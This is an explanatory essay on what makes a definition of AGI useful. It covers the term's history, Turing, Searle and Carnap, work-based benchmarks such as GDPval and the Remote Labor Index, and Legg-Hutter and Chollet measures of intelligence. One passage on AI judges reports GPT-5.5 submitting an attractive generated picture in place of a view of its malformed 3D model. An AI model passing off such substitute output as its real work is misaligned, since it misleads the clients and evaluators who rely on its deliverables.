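# What makes a definition of AGI useful, and whether a theory of intelligence matters more

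## Where the term AGI came from and what a definition can be asked to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a single machine with human-like breadth of ability. It could handle mathematics, office work, conversation and unfamiliar problems, whereas a chess program can only play chess. A small group of researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s. Several of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their goal, and some governments mention it in their policies. People still disagree about what a machine would have to do, or be, to count as AGI.

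The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. ARC Prize, a nonprofit on whose puzzle benchmark Astra had achieved one of its best results, cautioned against treating such results as proof of AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that by conventional definitions Astra "still falls short", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

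All of them were talking about the same model, but more test results might not have led them to agree, because they had not settled what the results were supposed to show. To settle that, they would have had to decide what kind of definition they wanted. Some critics think a theory of what causes intelligence should come before even that decision.

### From the imitation game to AGI

Alan Turing faced a version of the problem long before anyone spoke of AGI. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He rejected as absurd the idea of defining its terms by their normal use, since that would leave the answer to something like a Gallup poll. Instead, he replaced the question with a closely related one about a game. In this imitation game, a human interrogator questions a computer and a second human in writing and tries to work out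 which is the computer. The computer does well if the interrogator often guesses wrong.

Replacing the original question with a game lets people with quite different ideas about thinking agree on who won, without examining how the machine works. But someone who believes that thinking is more than good conversation can accept the result and still deny that it answers the original question.

The philosopher John Searle made that denial famous in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things, and "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. To argue against strong AI, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the man produces answers that readers outside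 take for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and would still not understand Chinese.

Whether or not Searle's Chinese room argument is right, strong AI in his sense is a claim about what goes on inside the machine, and a system could match people at every task without settling whether that claim is true. Later writers used "strong AI" loosely for any human-level machine, which blurred the distinction between what a machine can do and what goes on inside it. People still confuse the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that some people who talk about AGI today are really asking whether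 the machine is conscious or has a soul.

The older label, "artificial intelligence", had never had a precise meaning. John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026), a critic of the field, calls it a marketing term from the start, saying that McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name for a varied set of problems and some distance from the rival field of cybernetics. Her judgement of their motives is open to argument, but they did conjecture, without defining their terms, that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence.

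By the late 1990s, much of the work in artificial intelligence concerned single tasks. The symbol of the period was Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal, a broadly capable machine, and wanted a name that would return attention to it.

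Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, credits the first use of "artificial general intelligence" to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 article on automated military industry and the dangers of new technology, though almost nobody noticed. In 2001, a group of researchers who did not know of Gubrud's article began planning a book and could not agree on a title. They considered "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" but were satisfied with neither. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" on their mailing list. The group settled on it in 2002, the book came out some years later with Ben Goertzel as one of its editors, and a series of workshops with the same name began in 2006. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the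 term first.

This group mainly contrasted its work with "narrow AI", meaning systems built for one job. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term worked as a pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the group was pursuing trivial aims, some of which later helped advance the field. The contrast also set no end point. Goertzel and his colleagues expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving, and he described that level to Musser as "an arbitrary point".

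Each camp now accuses the other of changing what AGI means. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that recent writers have reduced it to high benchmark scores or a share of paid work. Agüera y Arcas makes the opposite complaint: people have confused generality with superhuman skill, and the first large language models, though barely articulate, already qualified by the older standard. Both complaints have some merit. The early ambition did include physical tasks, which later definitions dropped. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, in Science News, describes how the definition narrowed from any human task, including car repair, to any task at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable ones.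 But the term's history can't settle the dispute, because the people who popularised it were naming a research aim. Even the formal account that the critics cite, in which Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, makes it a matter of degree.

### Four kinds of definition

Part of the confusion comes from treating all definitions as attempts at the same thing.

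A dictionary definition, the kind Turing refused to rely on, describes how people use a word. "A machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence" is a fair description of what many people mean by "AGI", though any such description can be wrong about usage. Where people use the term differently, a correct definition has to list several senses, and it gives no reason to prefer one.

A stipulation is a speaker's statement of what they will mean by a term. In an earlier interview Huang had also said that AGI was here, but that time he defined it as an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* recounts. A stipulation can't be false, but it can be a poor choice or mislead listeners who hear the claim without the definition.

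An operational definition defines a term by the procedure used to decide whether it applies. *What is AGI?*, an older post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts with a loose idea, the capacity to pursue goals efficiently across many domains, and then offers procedures that might stand in for it. One is the coffee test, in which a robot must enter an average American house, find the coffee machine and the coffee, work out the buttons and make a cup. An observer can judge the result without holding any view about minds. One can also use the test without accepting operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means nothing beyond such a procedure. But the details of a procedure affect what it tests and how hard it is to pass. In the version of Turing's game that MIRI describes, tied to a $100,000 prize, a program would have to fool half the judges over 30 minutes while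 interpreting sound and pictures. Changing the judges or shortening the conversation would make it a different test, and possibly a much easier one.

The usual problem with operational definitions is that a machine meets them in an unexpected way. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, and that in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought a grandmaster-strength program would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Chess programs later beat every human player but could do nothing else. Chess was a sound test of chess skill, but the assumption that only a generally intelligent system could play so well was wrong. Newell's group had seen this danger, noting that a chess machine might turn out to be like the wheel, which moves people very well but doesn't explain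 how legs work.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a fourth kind, explication, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). To explicate a concept is to replace a vague one with a more exact one for some purpose. Carnap required the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses, exact, fruitful (by which he meant that people can state many general laws or theorems with it), and as simple as the other three requirements allow. His example was "fish", which in everyday speech once covered more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because they could say far more that was true of all the remaining animals, not because they had found that ordinary speakers were wrong about how they used the word.

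It is probably fairest to read the serious proposals for defining AGI as explications. Musser takes a modest step in that direction by separating how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but weak. Using one word for both properties invites disputes that using two would prevent. Since an explication serves a purpose, two people with different purposes can explicate "AGI" differently without either being wrong.

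### What a causal theory adds

None of these definitions explains how an intelligent system works. A causal theory of intelligence describes the mechanisms that produce intelligent behaviour well enough to predict what would happen if someone changed them. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard way of sorting such theories in his book *Vision* (1982), which describes three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The top level is what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute for the task. The middle level is the procedure it follows and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The lowest level is the physical system that carries out the procedure.

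Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. It computes addition, which suits the task because a bill should come to the same total in whatever order the cashier enters the goods. The procedure might be to write numbers in decimal digits, add from the right and carry. The physical system might be a set of gears or an electronic circuit. The levels are only loosely related, since many procedures compute the same sums, and a child with a pencil can follow the same procedure that the gears implement.

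Performance-based definitions of AGI address only the top level, and usually only the "what" half of it. Some researchers intend this. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, told Scientific American that her group focused on what a system can do rather than how it does it, though she granted that the "how" raises important scientific questions.

Two adding machines illustrate what the choice leaves out. One carries digits, and the other looks up its answers in a stored table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000. Both get the same score on a test that uses only numbers below 1,000, so a definition of "adder" based on that test covers both. But the second machine has no answer for four-digit numbers. A tester who knew the procedures could have predicted this difference without running another trial, and could also predict what would happen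 if someone removed the carrying step or deleted a page of the table. The test score alone doesn't support these predictions.

Someone could know everything about how both machines work and still not have decided whether the one with the table "really" adds, because that depends partly on what the word is used for. So a causal theory is not enough to settle a definition, though it may reveal differences that a good definition should reflect.

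### Four jobs for a definition

Whether a definition of AGI is useful depends on the use. Four uses recur in the debate, and they make different demands.

One use of a definition is to communicate. For this, it only needs to be clear enough that speaker and listener have roughly the same thing in mind, and a rough sense of the word is often enough. MIRI points out that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars without precise definitions of either. Communication fails when listeners take the word to mean very different things, as they could with the claims of September 2026.

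A definition can also be used to measure progress. This requires a scale on which a higher score means more of the same thing and scores from different years are comparable. A pass-or-fail test is poor at this because it shows no progress until a machine passes. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, complained to Science News that the goal is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap towards it and no reliable way to recognise when it has been reached.

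A definition can also trigger a decision, such as a legal duty or a payment. It must then give the same result whoever applies it, including parties who stand to lose money, and give it at a definite time. The term AGI once had this role in OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter article from Tech Trenches, repeats press reports that the 2023 contract tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Accountants could dispute the figure, but they would agree on what was being measured. A profit threshold doesn't help explain what intelligence is, but it didn't need to if the aim was to divide revenue.

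The last job is explanation, which is the hardest for a definition to do alone. If "AGI" means a system that can solve unfamiliar problems, then saying that a machine solved one because it is an AGI only repeats the definition. The explanation has to come from an account of how the machine works. A definition can help by grouping together systems that work alike, so that what researchers learn about one applies to the others. Zoologists gained this benefit when they stopped classifying whales as fish.

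## Defining AGI by the work it can do

People care about AGI mainly because it could take over paid work, speed up science and give a great deal of power to whoever controls it. One response is to define AGI by its effects, so that a machine counts as an AGI if it can do most of the work that people do for pay, regardless of what goes on inside it.

### The case for naming the effect

James Watt rated his steam engines in horsepower because his customers already used horses and wanted to know how many an engine would replace. The unit didn't depend on a theory of heat engines, which came decades later, and it let buyers compare engines of quite different designs. Defining AGI by the work it can do has the same appeal. A worker or a finance minister wants to know what work a machine can take over, and they can't infer that from "it has general intelligence" without a further argument.

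This kind of definition also remains more useful than chess did when machines succeed in an unexpected way. If machines did most jobs by a method nobody would call intelligent, they would still meet the definition, and the effects on wages and power would be much the same.

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed the classic version of this idea in a 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* treats the coffee test as a special case of the employment test. Nilsson didn't restrict the test to office work, and the sample jobs in his lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as computer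 programmer and financial examiner.

MIRI points out that he changed the test partway through. At first the programs had to perform the jobs. Later he required only that people be able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. A good deal of later confusion comes from switching between the first version, which is about the economy, and the second, which is about machines. MIRI suggested making the second version concrete with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each. Probably no human could pass them all, so the standard is superhuman in one respect. MIRI defended it by arguing that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train itself for each exam in turn.

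In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This went further than other definitions by leaving out intelligence and generality. He listed several ways AI could qualify. It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives the transition. Or it could drive the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

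Wages are a poor guide to the last two. Scientists earn a small share of the world's wages, so a system that could replace only scientists would do little of the world's paid work, but it might change the world more than one that replaced every cashier. Anyone who defines AGI by its effect therefore has to say which effect they mean.

### What "most economically valuable work" leaves open

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard divides this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without constant direction, and applies them to GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests automating multi-step workflows. Those scores are evidence about autonomy,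 but they can't show whether Astra meets the definition, because the Charter doesn't specify how to count work or which humans a system must outperform.

Whether a system does "most" of the work depends on which work is counted. Suppose an economy has four kinds of work, with total pay of 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, and a system outperforms people at the last three. It covers 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 units out of 100, which is most of the pay, so it meets that part of the definition. Now suppose that the kind paying 30 is physical, and that the definition applies only to work at a computer. The total falls to 70, of which the same system covers 20 + 10 = 30, or about 43%, so it no longer meets that part of the definition.

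Work could also be weighted by something other than pay. If each kind of work counts equally, the system covers three out of four kinds, or two out of three without physical work, and passes either way. Counting workers might give another answer. A measure based on pay also leaves out people who look after their own children or parents, because they receive no wage for it.

A cheap system will also tend to lower pay for the work it can do. Suppose pay for the last three kinds falls to a tenth of its earlier level, or 3, 2 and 1, while the first kind still pays 40. The system now covers 6 units out of 46, or 13%, so it no longer qualifies, even though it can do the same work as before. Fixing a base year, as Karnofsky did with 2016, avoids this, but a fixed list gradually becomes less representative of the work people do.

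"Outperform humans" also needs a more precise definition. The comparison could be with a typical worker, a trained professional or the best person in the field, and it could include or ignore cost. A system that does better work than every accountant but costs a hundred times as much would replace very few of them. Jobs also consist of many tasks. If a system does nine tenths of a job better than a person but can't do the rest, an employer still needs the person.

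OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which refers to an ability but not to its effect. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles in which AGI is less prominent than in the Charter.

Researchers can still use the Charter's definition if they fill each gap with an explicit choice. In the autumn of 2025, two groups made many of these choices, and made them differently.

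### Two ways of measuring it

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) selects occupations using national economic statistics. It takes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each, the occupations with the highest total pay among those that are mostly digital. An occupation counts as mostly digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its tasks (weighted by importance, relevance and frequency) as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. In terms of the four-kinds example, *GDPval* excludes the physical work before any work is counted.

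Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product to compare against. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client as an Excel file.

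Other experts in the same occupation rank unlabelled work from the professional and the model, and the model succeeds if it wins or ties. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a verdict on any single task is fairly noisy. They may also have recognised some models by their style. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

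In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, started instead from the freelancing platform Upwork. They took its 64 categories of work and removed those that didn't suit a standard test, such as physical work and work whose results take time to appear. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers, for $41 each on average. After discarding projects that were incomplete or required dealing with a client, they had 240, a few from outside Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds, with five animations, from photographs.

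Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but even careless judges would mostly agree when almost every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI systems' work becomes more complex.

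They also added up what clients had paid for the projects each system completed. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or about 1.2%, which is half the share of projects it completed. So the choice between counting pieces of work and counting pay matters in practice as well as in an invented economy.

### Why the results are so far apart

When Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks in February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro achieved the GDPval score by winning 60% of comparisons and tying another 14%. A reader who used GDPval to measure "most economically valuable work" could have concluded that AI had already passed the threshold, while one who used the Remote Labor Index would have concluded that it had hardly begun.

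Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores, current in July 2026, of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the rise comes from giving models more time and better tools. Models had an hour per project in the first tests, but in the newer ones they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. Better models probably account for much of the rest, because Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with much the same tools, though it had a bigger budget to cover its higher price.

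A third-party version of GDPval also rates newer models on the same tasks. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Fable 5. These ratings rank models against one another. In the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed, an AI judge compared the models' outputs with each other but not with human work, so the ratings couldn't show whether a model outperformed people.

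Using AI judges can also change the scores. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, for which its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to draw up a bathroom redesign. Its 3D model was malformed, and it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of that model. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to notice this, and current AI systems are still weak at operating that kind of software.

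The gap between the two benchmarks comes largely from the kind of work in them. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the products are mostly Office files. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of video, audio, 3D modelling and design, where models are weaker. This mix is partly due to a requirement that evaluators be able to inspect everything in a web browser, which ruled out work such as back-end programming. Including it might well have raised the scores. The Index's projects are also real commissions, whereas GDPval's experts devised their tasks for the benchmark.

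In the later results, which the Center for AI Safety grouped by how long each project had taken a professional, the models did no worse on the long projects. This counts against Brand and Burnham's suggestion that the length of the work also matters. They made it because the freelance projects take people about four times as long. The models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

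Both benchmarks make work tidier than it usually is. The model gets everything it needs in one brief, never has to ask what the client wants, and doesn't work with colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell. Brand and Burnham expect that even very high scores would mean that people could delegate and check more of their work, not that AI could replace whole jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) ran a more realistic trial in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They tested models on work that their research institute does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context for themselves. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a marking scheme, but work that earns two thirds of the marks may still need a person to finish it.

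### Ability, adoption and timing

Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't be enough to predict AI's effect on the economy, because employers also have to want AI, afford it and be allowed to use it. Patwardhan and colleagues measure ability directly instead of waiting for adoption figures, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. If adoption were part of the definition, a country could stop a system from counting as AGI by refusing to license it. Nilsson's later version of the employment test avoids this problem by requiring only that machines be able to do the jobs.

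People can also adopt AI for a job before it does that job as well as a human. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the number of writing projects on Upwork fell by 32% in a count covering 2025, and translation projects fell by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the platform as a whole. Huxiu attributes this to clients using ChatGPT to make the product descriptions and simple posters they used to pay for. If so, AI can replace freelancers without matching their quality, as long as its work is good enough and almost free. The counts can't rule out other causes, and demand for some work has grown. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. The state of the market therefore doesn't show whether AI outperforms humans.

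So the definition has to be about ability. But an AI with that ability would produce the effect people cared about only if it were cheap enough and the law allowed its use. The best versions of the definition include such conditions, as Karnofsky did when he required AI to do the work at roughly the cost of human labour.

Timing supports the same conclusion. People could say with confidence that an industrial revolution had happened only once it was well under way, and a government that wants to prepare for AGI can't wait that long. OpenAI can't either, because its Charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI would need tests of ability and a forecast based on them to judge that chance, because it couldn't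 do so by watching economic output.

Judging AGI by tests instead of by its effects gives up some of the advantage that a work-based definition has over chess. If a machine has already done most of the world's work, no one has to infer that it can. A score of 74% on GDPval shows only that a machine did well on a sample of tidy digital tasks. That sample is much closer to real work than chess is to thinking, but someone still has to show that success on it predicts success at real work.

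Another objection is that narrow products create great value too. A single popular product could meet a profit threshold like the one in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft without being general. The Charter's "most" excludes such a product, since one narrow product can't do most kinds of work. It doesn't exclude thousands of narrow systems that together do most work, since the Charter refers to "systems" in the plural. Someone who cares only about the effect can accept this. Karnofsky's term covers such a collection, and the difference may not matter much to a worker looking for a job. But the collection isn't the single, broadly capable machine that most people mean by AGI.

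Nilsson didn't want people to pass his test that way. He argued for general systems that could learn any job, as people do, rather than a special-purpose system for each one. Yet a score on the employment test can't separate the two approaches, because both may do the same jobs on the day of the test. The difference appears when the jobs change. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living. Those people could retrain for other work, but the calculator could only do arithmetic. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work "without overfitting", meaning without having merely adapted to those particular tasks, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as well. That seems plausible, but it depends heavily on the condition about overfitting. To check that condition, a tester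 would have to give the system a kind of work it had never done and see how well it learned.

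## Defining AGI by a test of learning

A tester can put a system in any unfamiliar situation, not just paid work, and measure how quickly it learns to cope. Defining AGI by such a test has practical advantages. Anyone can read the rules, another laboratory can repeat the measurement, and the result doesn't depend on wages or on whether employers want to buy the system.

A test can also prove its author wrong. ARC Prize expected that AI systems able to solve the puzzles in its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, would still need many more moves than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, less than six months after the benchmark's launch, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Someone who defines AGI as "true understanding", with no test attached, can't be proved wrong by a result like this.

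### A score over every possible environment

The most ambitious proposal is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which turns their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into an equation. An agent is anything that chooses actions. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any task fits this scheme. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are biased, a player who notices can change the guess and earn more.

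Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1. Write V for the total an agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K for the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The agent's score is then a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

universal intelligence = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Some weighting like this is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to favour agents that use Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their measure ranks Deep Blue below a crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have paid off. Deep Blue is superb in one fairly complex environment but useless elsewhere.

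A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. If K is 2, 3 and 5, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A's expected rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, so it scores 0.25 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.275. Agent B's expected reward is 0.6 in all three, so it scores about 0.244. A scores higher, although B does better in two of the three environments.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which the theory calls the "reference machine". On another machine, the first environment might need 3 bits and the second 2. A's total would then be 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175 and B's would still be 0.244, so B would now rank above A, although neither agent has changed.

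Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine. A standard theorem shows that changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. But K is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple, but Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the machine. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike considered picking a "natural" machine, for example one that other machines can simulate with a short program. He found that someone would still have to choose the machine on which to measure "short".

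Nobody can calculate the score exactly in any case, because K is not computable, meaning that no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on an approximate version and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward. One approach is to test the agent on randomly generated environments, but the tester has to choose a machine to generate them on, so the first problem comes back.

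Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a practical test. They compared it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call a sequence random if it has no significant regularity, but a statistician can only check for a limited list of regularities. If the list were the definition, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed every check. This is a good argument for keeping a definition separate from its tests, and it applies to any operational definition of AGI. But it doesn't help with the reference machine, because the machine is part of the definition. Some critics also reject the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor.

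Legg and Hutter thought that coping with a hard problem immediately showed experience, and that intelligence was the ability to adapt quickly. Their measure does penalize a slow learner, which loses reward while it explores. But it has a further difficulty as a test of learning, because it gives full credit to an agent whose programmers gave it the right habits from the start.

### Why Chollet discounts skill

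That difficulty is central to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). François Chollet, then at Google and later a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued that developers can give a machine skill at a task either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. He imagined a program that stores every situation it has seen along with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar old one. With unlimited examples, such a program could master any video game, yet it would have almost no ability to deal with anything else.

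His real example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can play a new character well on the first try.

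This gave Chollet an answer to the old complaint that critics withdraw the word "intelligent" whenever a machine succeeds at something. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can reasonably infer that they could learn other things. That inference doesn't hold for a machine that acquired its skill differently. Chollet thought the intelligence behind a chess program was in the people who wrote it. He concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

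He therefore defined the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is how well the system ends up performing. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that fits the practice examples. The full version weights each task by how much people value it and averages over the courses of practice a system might go through.

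Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.3 units of experience, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second learns more slowly and needs 1.5 units, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.25. A third system has the whole solution built in, so the task has a difficulty of 0 for that system, and it scores 0 however well it performs.

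Chollet defined these quantities with the same kind of program length that Legg and Hutter used, so his formula can't be computed exactly either. But he disagreed with them that a universal scale makes sense. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He took this as a sign that human intelligence is specialised, just as a fit human body is adaptable on land but helpless in most of the universe. He argued that a measure has to start from a chosen range of tasks, and that the sensible choice is the range that matters to people. His approach replaces Legg and Hutter's hidden choice of machine with an explicit choice of tasks, which people can debate.

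ARC Prize later turned this into a definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet only wanted a definition that would be useful to researchers, and he said that other definitions could be valid in other contexts.

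### Holding knowledge and practice fixed

Chollet couldn't compute the formula, so he designed a test that would hold parts of it roughly constant. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The test-taker then sees a new "before" grid and must draw its "after" exactly. The rule in one task is to find the shape that appears most often, and in another it is to complete a symmetrical pattern.

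Each task gives only a few examples, which limits experience. To limit priors, Chollet used only what psychologists think infants already assume about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, and left out language and real-world pictures. To keep generalisation difficulty high, he gave each task its own rule and kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The score is just the share of tasks solved, so it indicates efficiency only to the extent that these controls work.

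He admitted several weaknesses. He hadn't measured how difficult the tasks were by the formula's definition, or shown that success on them predicted success at anything else. There might be an unintelligent shortcut to solving them. His human baseline came from only three people, all with high IQs, and at least one of them had solved each task.

The test remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. By the end of the 2024 competition, the best score had risen from 33% to 55.5%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), and some of the strongest entries further trained a model on each task's examples before answering. Shortly afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did so well that *ARC-AGI-2*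 (2025) cites its result as a reason for a harder version.

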